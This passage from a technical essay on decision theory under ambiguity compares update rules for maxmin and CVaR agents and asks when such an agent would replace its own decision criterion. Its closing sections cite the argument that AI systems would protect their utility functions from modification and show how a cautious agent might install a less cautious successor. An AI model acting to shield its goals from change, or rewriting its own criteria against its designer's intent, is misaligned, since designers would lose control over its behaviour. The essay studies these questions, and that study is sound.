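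The rules also guarantee only that the plan remains among the best choices. With the priors in the table, tossing a coin between red and blue after "not green" is worth 1/2, the same as betting on blue, although beforehand the plan to toss a coin was worth only 7/12. The bettor could break this tie by keeping fewer priors, but that is not always possible. Suppose one bet pays 1 on red and 2 on blue, another pays 3 on red and 0 on blue, both pay 1 on green, and she can choose any mixture of the two. Beforehand, the equal mixture is strictly best, with a value of 4/3. After "not green", she will stay with it only if her lowest probability for red is exactly 1/2, and then a mixture that pays 1.5 on either colour is just as good.

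If the prior set is rectangular for the news in question, the largest updated set that preserves the plan contains the updates of all the priors. The rule is then the same as prior-by-prior updating, and the agent satisfies consequentialism.

### Carrying the excluded branches forward

Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor proposed a different rule as part of infra-Bayesianism. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes infra-Bayesianism as a mathematical framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence, which grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment.

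Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure. In the finite version that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements, an a-measure consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda\ge0$ and an offset $b\ge0$. It values a plan $f$ at

$$\lambda E_\mu[u(f)]+b.$$

For this purpose, an infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent picks the plan with the highest minimum value over the set. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every a-measure has scale 1 and offset 0.

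After an observation $x$, the agent updates each a-measure in three steps. It conditions $\mu$ on $x$ by Bayes' rule, multiplies the scale by the probability that $\mu$ gave to $x$, and adds to the offset the utility that it expected from the branches that $x$ rules out. If $w(\omega)$ is the utility of the plan on an excluded history $\omega$, the new values are

$$\mu'=\mu(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \lambda'=\lambda\,\mu(x),\qquad b'=b+\lambda\sum_{\omega\notin x}\mu(\omega)\,w(\omega).$$

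In the urn, $w$ is the payoff of 1 on green. After "not green", three of the bettor's priors become the following a-measures.

| Blue balls | Scale | Probability of red | Offset | Value of $f$ | Value of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The lowest values are 1/2 for $f$ and 2/3 for $g$, the same as before the announcement, because the scale and offset restore what Bayes' rule removes, so each a-measure still gives the expected utility of the whole plan. Strict preferences between plans that agree on green therefore stay strict, and the tie with the coin toss does not arise.

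The update needs the offsets as well as the scales. In Grünwald and Halpern's pair of mirror-image models, the best plan is always to guess $Y=1$. The first model gives $X=0$ a probability of 0.9, and gives $Y=1$ a probability of 0.9 after $X=0$. The second gives 0.1 in both cases. After $X=0$, an agent that kept only the scales would value a guess of 1 at 0.81 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, and a guess of 0 at 0.09 under both. It would guess 0, which has the better worst case, against both its plan and the evidence. Scaling down a model that predicted the observation badly lowers all its values, which makes it more likely to be the worst case. Adding the offsets, 0.01 for the first model and 0.81 for the second, corrects this. A guess of 1 is then worth 0.82 under both models, while a guess of 0 is worth only 0.10 under the first, so the agent guesses 1, as planned.

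The full rule also rescales the values, without changing the ranking, so that a sure 0 on the remaining branches is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. In the urn, a sure 0 after "not green" is worth 1/6 before rescaling and a sure 1 is worth 1, so the rescaled values are 2/5 for red and 3/5 for blue. These are the probabilities of the two colours given "not green" in the urn with 45 blue balls. If green pays 0, the same calculation gives 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue, which are their probabilities given "not green" in the urn with 15 blue balls.

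The gap between the two sure payoffs before rescaling, here 5/6, plays the role of the probability of the observation, and equals it for a single distribution. If an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over several infradistributions, it multiplies the prior weight of each by its gap. This works like Bayes' rule, except that a hypothesis loses all its weight if the agent's remaining choices cannot affect the worst case under it.

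### What each rule has to remember

An agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff's rule has to remember its plan for the current branch and the alternatives available there. It can forget the payoffs on the excluded branches, because they are the same for every plan it compares and so cancel. A bettor who remembers only that she planned to bet on blue instead of red still keeps the right priors.

An infra-Bayesian agent can forget the options it had, but for each prior it must store a scale and an offset. The assistant that was unsure whether its user wanted files or letters similarly kept the morning's reward under each hypothesis, though the offset comes from branches the agent never reached rather than from the past.

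With the offsets in place, infra-Bayesian preferences depend on the feasible options only through the plan that determines $w$. The extra bet that pays 4/7 is worth 9/14 after "not green", and its availability does not affect preferences between the other bets. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result does not apply, because the agent's updated preferences no longer satisfy the conditions of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under those conditions, adding the same sure amount to two bets cannot reverse their order. Suppose both of the bettor's options pay an extra 1 on red or blue. After "not green" this is a sure gain, yet it reverses an infra-Bayesian bettor's preference, and she now prefers the bet that favours red, by 4/3 to 7/6. The extra payment was not certain beforehand, because she would not have received it on green.

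The offsets can also be wrong. Suppose the bettor thinks that green would have paid $c$ when it would really have paid 1. If she cannot randomise, she still bets on blue when $c$ is at least 1/2. When $c$ is lower, she switches to red, which reduces the ex ante value of her strategy from 2/3 to 1/2. If she can randomise, she bets on blue with probability $c$ and loses $(1-c)/6$, so small errors cause only small losses.

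An error about her own conduct can be harder to correct. In the first guessing game with the bookie, the agent's best plan is to guess 1 whatever $X$ turns out to be, which is right with probability 2/3. Suppose she sees $X=0$ and assumes that she would have tossed a coin after $X=1$. Tossing a coin now gives her 1/2 overall whatever the distribution, while guessing 1 is worth only 1/3 in the worst case and guessing 0 only 1/6, so she tosses a coin. If she makes the corresponding assumption after $X=1$, she tosses a coin there too, and both assumptions are correct. She has a consistent plan worth 1/2 and never moves to the one worth 2/3. The infra-Bayesian rule preserves whatever plan supplies the offsets, so the agent still has to find the best plan at the outset. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the offset only as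 helping to preserve consistency between evaluations before and after an observation, and this limited claim seems right.

Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this problem by defining their rules only for plans that were optimal beforehand. Their rules therefore don't cover an agent that has already departed from its optimal plan.

### An investor who learns about returns

In the urn example, news rules out one of the three colours. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, studies an agent who uses news mainly to learn about a fixed unknown quantity. For example, an investor thinks that a risky asset has the same probability of a high return in every period, either 0.75 or 0.25. Her prior probability that it is 0.75 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Her prior set combines each of these beliefs with the same model of how returns depend on the unknown probability.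 Like the statisticians' sets that Lim discusses, it is not rectangular for someone who sees only the data.

Knox has the decision maker solve the problem once, at the start. She finds the least favourable prior, the one under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. From then on she acts on that prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, the least favourable priors are those with 30 to 45 blue balls, the same ones that Hanany and Klibanoff keep. If someone later offers her a choice she had not planned for, she ranks the options as she would have at the start, using the full prior set.

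Knox works out a two-period case in which a risky asset returns 1.25 or 0.8 and a riskless asset returns their average. Under the least favourable prior the two hypotheses are equally likely, so the investor stays out of the risky asset at first. Her probability of a high return in the second period is 5/8 if the first return was high, so she buys the asset, and 3/8 if it was low, so she sells it short.

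An investor who uses the rectangular hull can have a different worst case after each return. After a high return, the worst case is that the first hypothesis had a prior probability of only 1/4, which makes the chance of another high return 1/2. After a low return, the worst case is a prior probability of 3/4, and the chance is again 1/2. She therefore never invests in the risky asset. Knox reports that she would need about 39% more initial wealth to be as well off as the first investor, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. His own formula for the value of the problem gives about 1.6%, so using the hull costs her little in this example.

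Knox also objects to the hull because it makes the investor care about the order of returns. For the coin whose unknown bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on heads then tails should be as good as a bet on tails then heads, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them should not help. With the original prior set, both bets and the random choice are worth 0.24. With the hull, each bet is worth 0.16 and the random choice is worth 0.20, so the agent prefers to randomise even though the two bets are equally likely to win whatever the bias.

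### Should excluded branches count?

All these rules let something that can no longer happen affect a choice. After "not green", the bettor faces the same two bets and has the same evidence about the urn whether green would have paid 1 or 0. Yet an infra-Bayesian bettor acts as if the urn held 45 blue balls in one case and 15 in the other. If green would have paid 0, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule has her discard the urns with the most blue balls, although those are the urns that made "not green" likely. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge that one may see dynamic consistency as a form of rationalisation, since the rules that satisfy it are those that support earlier choices. Their updated sets are hard to defend as beliefs about the urn and are better read as representing a preference for the plan.

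The usual defence of these rules goes back to Mark Machina, and Knox follows it, as do Hanany and Klibanoff. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore excluded branches because each branch adds separately to a plan's value. For a maxmin agent, the value of betting on blue depends on what green pays, and this was already true before the announcement. If she then evaluates the remaining branch on its own, she ignores a dependence that she took into account when she made the plan. On this view, she should judge her later choice by what it contributes to the whole plan.

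This defence shows that consequentialism is not a neutral default for an agent with Ellsberg preferences. It does not show that the agent should have those preferences, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein would count the same dependence between branches as a reason to give them up. It also does not fully answer the complaint about timing, because the hedge that made blue attractive beforehand is gone once the agent knows the ball is not green.

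How serious this is depends on whether the other branches ever occur. Suppose the bettor has to fix a policy for a long series of draws from the same urn, with replacement. Betting on blue after every "not green" wins two thirds of the rounds in the long run, whatever the mix, while betting on red could win as few as half. She has good reason to count the green draws, because they occur in other rounds. With only one draw there are no other rounds, and the guarantee of 2/3 includes a green draw that could have happened but didn't. The defence then has to rest on the value of carrying out a plan that was best when she made it.

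The rules also require a starting point for the plan. Suppose a second bettor joins the game just after "not green", with beliefs equal to the first bettor's prior-by-prior update. The second bettor has no earlier plan and bets on red, while the first bettor bets on blue. The two may agree on every fact about the urn and face the same bets, and differ only in when they began to plan. A defender of these rules can accept this because the bettors are completing different plans, but must then say which moment counts as the start for an agent that has been making decisions all along.

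## Would the agent change its own decision criterion?

The bettor who updates prior by prior knows before the announcement that she will abandon her plan, so she might want to change in advance the rule she will use to choose later. An agent is reflectively stable if, judging by its current decision criterion, it would not want to replace that criterion with another. Whether a maxmin or CVaR agent is reflectively stable depends on what it will learn, which options it will have, and when it can change its criterion.

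### Choosing a successor

Suppose that at time 0, before any news arrives, the agent can also choose a successor criterion $D$, which its later self will use for every decision. The agent values $D$ at $V(f_D)$, where $f_D$ is the resulting plan and $V$ uses the agent's present criterion and prior set. $D$ can be the present criterion, and a sophisticated agent values that option by the plan it would actually carry out. The agent therefore wants to change exactly when some available successor would lead to a plan with a higher ex ante value. The most it can gain is the value of commitment, which is 1/6 for the bettor if she cannot randomise.

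*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a general model of this kind of choice. One part of each action affects the environment, and the other selects the agent's next policy or, in a second version of the model, its next utility function. If the agent has only one policy to select, it is an ordinary agent that cannot modify itself. Choosing a successor criterion fits the first version, because the bettor values her payoffs the same way throughout and changes only how she chooses.

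The model at time 0 assumes that the change is free and reliable, and that nobody else reacts to it. The last assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to how it expects the agent to choose, so a new criterion can change what is in the box. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, note that causal decision theorists already accept that an agent might pay to change its criterion there. In the urn example, a criterion matters only through the choices it leads to, so a wish to change it needs another explanation.

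### When the agent has a reason to change

If the prior set is rectangular for the order in which news actually arrives, the agent has no reason to change its criterion. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, every plan that is best after each observation is also best beforehand, even if some of the priors rule out some of the observations. Epstein and Schneider's recursion gives the same result for longer trees. The plan the agent will carry out therefore already has the highest ex ante value, and no successor can improve on it. If a successor would do equally well, the agent is indifferent to the change.

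The converse is a short derivation from the definitions rather than a published theorem. Take a tree with a single announcement and a closed, convex prior set that is not rectangular. Its hull is strictly larger, so some plan $f$ has a lower maxmin value over the hull than over the original set. Write $\hat V(f)$ for the value over the hull, which is

$$\hat V(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_x P(x)\,V_x(f)\;<\;V(f).$$

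Now let the agent choose, after each observation $x$, between continuing with $f$ and taking a sure amount $V_x(f)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon>0$. It will always take the sure amount, and randomizing between the two would not do better. Before the observation, the plan to always take the sure amount is worth $\hat V(f)+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this is less than $V(f)$, so the agent would prefer a successor that continues with $f$. So for every non-rectangular set of this kind, some decision problem gives the agent a reason to change its decision criterion.

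That problem may lie outside the class the agent expects to face. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ is either certainly 0 or certainly 1. The set of models is not rectangular, but the agent has no reason to change its criterion as long as the coin affects neither its options nor their payoffs. It does have a reason when the options depend on the coin in the following way. Suppose the agent chooses after heads between a sure 0.1 and a ticket that pays 1 if $Y=0$, and after tails between a sure 0.1 and a ticket that pays 1 if $Y=1$. Each ticket has a worst case of 0, so the agent takes the 0.1 after either result. The plan to take the ticket after either result is worth 0.5, because it wins half the time under either model.

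### What the bettor would install

At time 0, the bettor has no reason to choose a successor that uses the rectangular hull, even though such an agent never abandons a plan. The hull has the same updated beliefs as the original set, so after "not green" the successor bets on red, just as she would have done herself, which is worth 1/2 by her original set. The hull makes the later choice agree with the earlier ranking by changing the ranking, but she is happy with her ranking and wants a different later choice.

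| Successor | Green pays 1 | Green pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Present criterion, prior-by-prior updating | Red, 1/2 | Red, 1/3 |
| Maxmin over the rectangular hull | Red, 1/2 | Red, 1/3 |
| Plan-preserving update rule | Blue, 2/3 | Red, 1/3 |
| Bayesian who gives blue a probability of 0.4 | Blue, 2/3 | Blue, 1/6 |

Each entry gives the successor's bet after "not green" and the value of that strategy under the original set. The values are calculated directly and exclude the option of tossing a coin.

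A successor that uses the hull can even be worse than no change. If the agent with the coin of unknown bias must commit to a choice before the first toss, it takes the bet worth 0.48, while a successor that uses the hull would take the sure 0.45. The hull appeals to those who think an agent should be consistent, as Bastianello and colleagues do, but an agent that judges successors by the plans they carry out has no reason to prefer it.

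A plan-preserving rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's or the infra-Bayesian update, serves the bettor well because she carries out whichever plan is best by her original set, though it requires some extra memory.

She could also install an ordinary Bayesian as her successor. Any Bayesian who gives blue a probability above 1/3 bets on blue after "not green". More generally, a minimax theorem implies that a suitable prior exists. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the ex ante maxmin plan is also a best plan for an expected-utility maximiser with a certain prior $P^*$, a weighted average of distributions in the set. Knox's investor acts on this least favourable prior, and in the urn any prior with 30 to 45 blue balls works.

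The theorem guarantees that the maxmin plan is among the best under $P^*$, but other plans may tie with it. At exactly 30 blue balls, the Bayesian successor is indifferent between red and blue and may bet on red. The bettor can avoid this by choosing a prior with more blue balls, but an agent whose best plan involves randomising may not be able to avoid ties. With the earlier pair of bets, which pay 1 on red and 2 on blue or 3 on red and 0 on blue, the best plan was an equal mixture, worth 4/3. A Bayesian who thinks blue more likely than red takes the first bet, one who thinks it less likely takes the second, and one who thinks them equally likely is indifferent. Judged by the original set, either bet alone is worth only 7/6. If the agent keeps its criterion, it will take the first bet with probability 3/4, which is worth 5/4. A Bayesian successor that always takes the same bet is therefore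 worse than no change. To secure the 4/3, the agent would have to add an instruction to toss a fair coin when indifferent.

### What a CVaR agent would install

In the coin problem at level 1/2, the agent plans to gamble after heads, but she will take the sure 4 if she applies CVaR again at that point. An expected-utility maximiser with utility $\min(x,10)$ would carry out her plan, because after heads it values the gamble at 5 and the sure payment at 4. By her own criterion, becoming that maximiser is worth 5, while keeping CVaR is worth 4.

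The utility function comes from the target in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Since $\min(Z,z)=z-(z-Z)^+$, minimising the expected shortfall from a fixed target $z$ is the same as maximising the expectation of $\min(Z,z)$. Every CVaR problem with a best target $z^*$ therefore has a successor that maximises the expectation of $\min(Z,z^*)$. If rewards arrive over time, the utility function applies to their discounted total.

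Ties do no harm here, so this case is simpler than the maxmin one. Let $h$ be any plan that maximises the expectation of $\min(Z,z^*)$. The formula takes a maximum over targets, so the CVaR of $h$ is at least its score at the target $z^*$, and that score is the highest CVaR any plan can reach. If several plans tie as the successor's best, they are therefore all optimal by the original criterion. In the maxmin case, tied plans have the same value under the worst-case prior, but some may do much worse under another prior.

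These successors would not want a further change. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that an expected-utility maximiser judges its own way of choosing to be best, provided its choices do not affect the state of the world and it updates by Bayes' rule. A maxmin agent with the hull is also stable, because its set is rectangular. An agent that still counts the excluded branches as it did at the start is stable too, provided it remembers them correctly. Because very different criteria are stable, the agent cannot decide which one to adopt by stability alone. It decides by the criterion it has at the time of the choice.

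### When the agent does not know which problem it will face

An agent that modifies itself usually does so before it knows exactly which decisions lie ahead. Pettigrew and colleagues examine this case by having the agent choose a picking strategy, which specifies an option for every decision problem it might face. They call a decision theory self-undermining if an agent who uses it to choose a picking strategy must reject the strategies that follow the theory.

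They use an Ellsberg urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, to show that the maxmin rule is self-undermining. In the first problem, the agent can take either £10 if the ball drawn is red, or a sure £1 plus £10 if it is black. In the second, it can take either £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or a sure £1 plus £10 if it is red or yellow. If pounds are units of utility, the maxmin agent gives up the sure £1 both times to avoid the ambiguous bet, because the worst-case expected values are 3.33 against 1 in the first problem and 6.67 against 4.33 in the second.

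Suppose each problem is equally likely to come up, whatever the colour of the ball. The agent's own choices pay on red in one problem and on black or yellow in the other, so they average 5 for any ball. The opposite choices also pay on each colour once, but they add the extra pound in both problems, so they average 6. At time 0 the agent therefore prefers a successor that makes the opposite choices. A Bayesian who thinks that all three colours are equally likely would also make the opposite choices.

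This result applies more widely than the earlier reversals. A plan-preserving rule that starts once the agent knows its problem keeps the Ellsberg choices, but an agent that can modify itself before then may prefer a successor that doesn't make them. Learning which problem it faces is news, and the agent's prior set isn't rectangular for this news, because both problems involve the same unknown urn and a rectangular set would allow a different urn for each. Any agent with an ambiguous event in its prior set can therefore have a reason to change. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered a bet on the event or against it. In either case, the agent can choose between 0.45 and a ticket that pays 1 if the bet wins. It takes the 0.45 each time because the ticket's worst-case expected value is 0.4, although a plan to take the ticket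 each time is worth 0.5 whatever the event's probability.

However, the agent has no strict reason to change its criterion if the chance of facing the first of the two urn problems could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case for its own choices is then 3.33, and no other strategy guarantees more, because the first problem may be certain to occur and the urn may contain no black balls. The agent also has no strict reason to change if it suspects that someone fills the urn after choosing the problem, because its prior set should then allow a different urn for each problem.

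### A single prior for all problems

If the agent has a definite probability for each possible problem, independent of the state of the world, the same minimax idea can be used to find its best successor. Let $F(p)$ be the average utility, over all the problems, that an expected-utility maximiser with belief $p$ expects. $F$ is convex in $p$. Let $p^*$ be the belief in the agent's convex prior set at which $F$ is lowest. The best successor always maximises expected utility under $p^*$.

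This successor's average utility is linear in the belief $p$ used to evaluate it. If ties have probability zero, this linear function is tangent to $F$ at $p^*$. Since $F$ doesn't fall as one moves from $p^*$ into the rest of the set, neither does the tangent, so the successor's average utility is at least $F(p^*)$ under every belief in the set. No other strategy guarantees more, because none does better under $p^*$. With a wide enough spread of possible problems, a maxmin agent would therefore replace itself with a Bayesian. The successor's prior still reflects some caution, but the successor shows no ambiguity aversion within any particular problem.

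Calculations in an earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), support the same conclusion. The draft considers problems with two states and two options, where each of the four utilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent thinks that the first state has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, it prefers a Bayesian successor that uses the midpoint, 0.2, to itself. In this setting $F$ is symmetric around 1/2 and lowest there, so by the tangent argument the best successor uses the probability in the range that is closest to 1/2, which is 0.3.

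Other rules for sets of priors lead to similar results. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one prior, so an agent could act on one prior in one problem and on another in the next. Pettigrew and colleagues show that if the problem and the state are independent under every prior, an agent who uses E-admissibility to choose a strategy must act on a single prior throughout, except in problems to which that prior gives probability zero. They consider it an open question how far this differs from allowing a person to choose any one of several precise priors.

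By contrast, the plain maximin rule, which looks only at the worst possible outcome, passes the test. Pettigrew notes that with utilities between 0 and 1, every decision theory might face a problem in which both options give 0, so no theory has a better worst case than maximin. This agrees with the result for rectangular sets, because plain maximin is equivalent to using the set of all priors, which is rectangular whatever order the news arrives in. Stability can be a weak recommendation, though, because a rule that permits every option is also stable.

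### Risk-averse agents and exploitable choices

Similar questions arise for risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's rule, which replaces the probability $p$ of receiving at least a given amount with a weight $r(p)$. CVaR has the same form with $r(p)=\max(0,\,1-(1-p)/\alpha)$, though Buchak requires $r$ to be strictly increasing. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, for some beliefs about the problems ahead, an agent using a rule of this general kind would prefer to use a different one. In their construction, the agent either faces a particular choice or receives a fixed payment, depending on chance. The coin problem has this structure, with the choice on heads and the payment of 10 on tails.

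An agent can be exploitable in one sequence of decisions and still not want to change its decision criterion. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example with $r(p)=p^3$, a very risk-averse weight. A tennis player has an even chance of winning her match. The agent is first offered a bet that pays 2 if she wins and −1 if she loses. It is then offered, with equal probability, either the bet with these payoffs swapped or the same bet again. The agent declines every bet, although accepting both the first bet and the swapped one would have gained it 1 for certain.

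At the outset, however, the agent does not know which sequence it will face. The natural remedy is to accept the first bet, accept the reverse bet if it comes, and decline the repeated one. Under the agent's own rule, this strategy is worth about −0.14 because it leaves a 1/4 chance of losing 1. Declining every bet is worth 0, and no other strategy is worth more. The agent therefore keeps its rule. Exploitation arguments like the one about the bettor who pays twice show only that a different rule would do better in some possible sequence. Whether the agent would change its rule depends on how it weighs that sequence against the others.

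An agent that wants to change its decision criterion may still prefer to be risk-averse rather than risk-neutral. In Pettigrew's 2023 calculations, with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a probability of 0.3 for the first state, an agent with $r(p)=p^2$ prefers successors whose exponent lies between about 1.2 and 2. It does not prefer an expected-utility maximiser, whose exponent is 1. With some other beliefs about the prices at which it will be offered a bet, the same agent prefers a slightly more risk-averse successor, with an exponent of 2.1. These are numerical results for particular cases, which did not include CVaR.

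### How far the argument carries

A successor fitted to one problem may fail in another. The Bayesian who gives blue a probability of 0.4 is right for the version of the urn in which green pays 1. If green turns out to pay 0, the Bayesian still bets on blue, which is worth 1/6 under the original set. The bettor would have had 1/3 if she had kept her criterion. In the coin problem, if tails pays 5 instead of 10, the successor with utility $\min(x,10)$ still gambles after heads, which is worth 2.5 under the original criterion. An unchanged CVaR agent would have taken the 4.

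A successor that merely copies a plan may also be left with poor instructions if the original agent's model of the starting point was wrong. Grand-Clément points out that in ordinary MDPs, a policy can be optimal from a given starting point and still prescribe bad actions in states it never reaches from there. Grand-Clément compares the stronger requirement, optimality from every starting point, to subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires good play even in parts of a game that the players do not reach. A maxmin agent may be unable to meet this stronger requirement, as in the example with a random starting state.

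With the same prior set, the bettor's decision also depends on when she can first change her criterion. Before the announcement, she would install a successor that bets on blue. If her first chance comes after "not green", she judges successors by her updated set, prefers red by 2/5 to 1/3, and keeps her criterion. If it comes before she knows which bets she will face, she may prefer a successor without Ellsberg preferences. Choosing the earliest date would not settle the question, because an agent at that date needs beliefs about every problem it might meet, and if those beliefs are vague enough, it no longer has a reason to change.

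New sources of information can also give an agent a reason to change its criterion. A bettor who expects to hear only whether the ball is red has a rectangular set and no reason to change. If she then learns that she will hear whether it is green instead, changing is worth 1/6 to her. An agent that acquires a new sensor or adviser may therefore stop being stable even though its beliefs about the urn have not changed.

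Suppose the modification fails with probability $e$, leaving the bettor with nothing whichever ball is drawn. The modified successor is then worth $(1-e)\times 2/3$, which is more than the 1/2 she would get without the modification as long as $e$ is below 1/4. If she can toss a coin after the news, keeping her present criterion is worth 7/12, so $e$ must be below 1/8. A maxmin agent also applies her worst-case criterion to the modification itself. If she thinks the risk of failure could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, she assumes 30%, values the modification at about 0.47, and declines it. A fee can also deter her, since the modification is not worth buying if it costs more than the value of commitment.

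The argument also treats the later self as the same agent with one more observation, which the tree already contained. In practice, the later self may have had more time to think, and may have found a hypothesis missing from the prior set or an error in a calculation. An agent that binds its later self to today's prior set loses the benefit of these discoveries. It could add the possible results of future reasoning to the tree as observations, so that the plan responds to them, but only if it can describe those results in advance.

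Whether an agent can foresee her change of mind is a rough guide to whether she should trust her later self more. The bettor already knows that she will prefer red after "not green", and she knows every consideration that will lead her to that preference. It will reflect no new insight, so she has no reason to defer to it. If she instead expects to understand urns better tomorrow, but doesn't know how that will change her choice, she has a good reason to leave her later self free to choose.

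### Does the wish to change count against the criterion?

Pettigrew and colleagues think that a theory of rational choice is incorrect if it is self-undermining, meaning that it prohibits choosing in the way it prescribes. If such a theory were correct about which choices are permissible, it would be impermissible to follow the correct theory. But following the correct theory can't be impermissible, at least when it takes no resources and involves no errors. They borrow a comparison from David Lewis, who imagined a consumer magazine that nobody could fully trust because it rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

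One reply is to apply the theory only to ordinary choices and not to the choice of a theory. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that every choice between picking strategies has an ordinary counterpart with the same probabilities and payoffs, so a theory that depends only on probabilities and payoffs must treat the two alike. Another reply is to change how the agent updates. The best picking strategy can agree with the theory if the agent's credences shift when it learns which problem it faces, even though learning this gives it no information about the state. Pettigrew and colleagues call this "a significant bullet to bite". Hanany and Klibanoff's rule has a similar drawback when it discards priors that the evidence does not count against.

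In the bettor's case, the charge is weaker than the comparison with the magazine suggests, because her two rankings belong to different dates. A defender of consequentialism can hold that blue is the right choice before the news and red is the right choice after it, and accept that a rational person may have to act against her earlier wishes. But the defender cannot also claim that the bettor's way of choosing serves her well by her initial standard. By that standard it leaves her 1/6 worse off, and the loss does not come from temptation, a mistake or a change in what she wants.

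### Self-modifying agents and cautious designers

Earlier work on self-modifying agents mostly reached the opposite result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an expected-utility maximiser will not change its utility function or its discounting if it evaluates each possible change by its current utility function and makes a change only for a strict gain. The paper cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would try to protect their utility functions from modification. The reasoning is that an agent with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, so the change is a loss by the present goals.

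The same reasoning leads the bettor to change her criterion, because she too judges successors by what she wants now. An expected-utility maximiser that keeps its utility function and updates by Bayes' rule will also keep its plans, but a maxmin agent that keeps its criterion will not. She changes her rule for choosing to get more of what she values at time 0, and the payoffs on the tickets matter to her exactly as before. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* reports that some pitfalls arise only when agents can modify their utility functions, so whether an agent changes its goals or only its way of pursuing them also matters for safety.

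A designer may give an agent a maxmin or CVaR criterion to keep it away from actions that could turn out very badly, and so needs to know which guarantee the agent's self-modification would preserve. A successor chosen for a known problem has at least as good a worst case as before over the whole plan, but it may have a worse one at a particular point in the tree. For example, after "not green", the successor that bets on blue accepts a worst case of 1/3 when it could have had 2/5. This should be acceptable to a designer who wanted the best guarantee over the whole plan, but it defeats the criterion's purpose if the designer wanted the agent to be cautious at each moment, given what it then knows.

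The loss is larger in problems the agent did not foresee. The bettor would pay at most 1/6 for a ticket that pays 1 on blue, because there may be as few as 15 blue balls. Her Bayesian successor would pay up to 0.4. Without the payment on tails, a CVaR agent at level 1/2 prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, but the successor built for the coin problem prefers the gamble. The original agent could accept these successors without making a mistake by its own criterion if it gave such problems little or no probability when it made the change.

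Blocking self-modification would not remove the motive for it. The sophisticated bettor who cannot rewrite her rule still has reason to hand the decision to someone else, accept the safe ticket, or pay not to hear the announcement. A designer can remove the motive for a particular order of news by giving the agent a set that is rectangular for that order. This makes the agent more pessimistic, and the designer would have to revise the set whenever the agent's sources of information changed. The designer can instead build in a plan-preserving rule from the beginning. The agent then has no plan-related reason to replace its criterion, but the designer has decided for it which date counts as the beginning and how much it must remember about the branches that did not occur.
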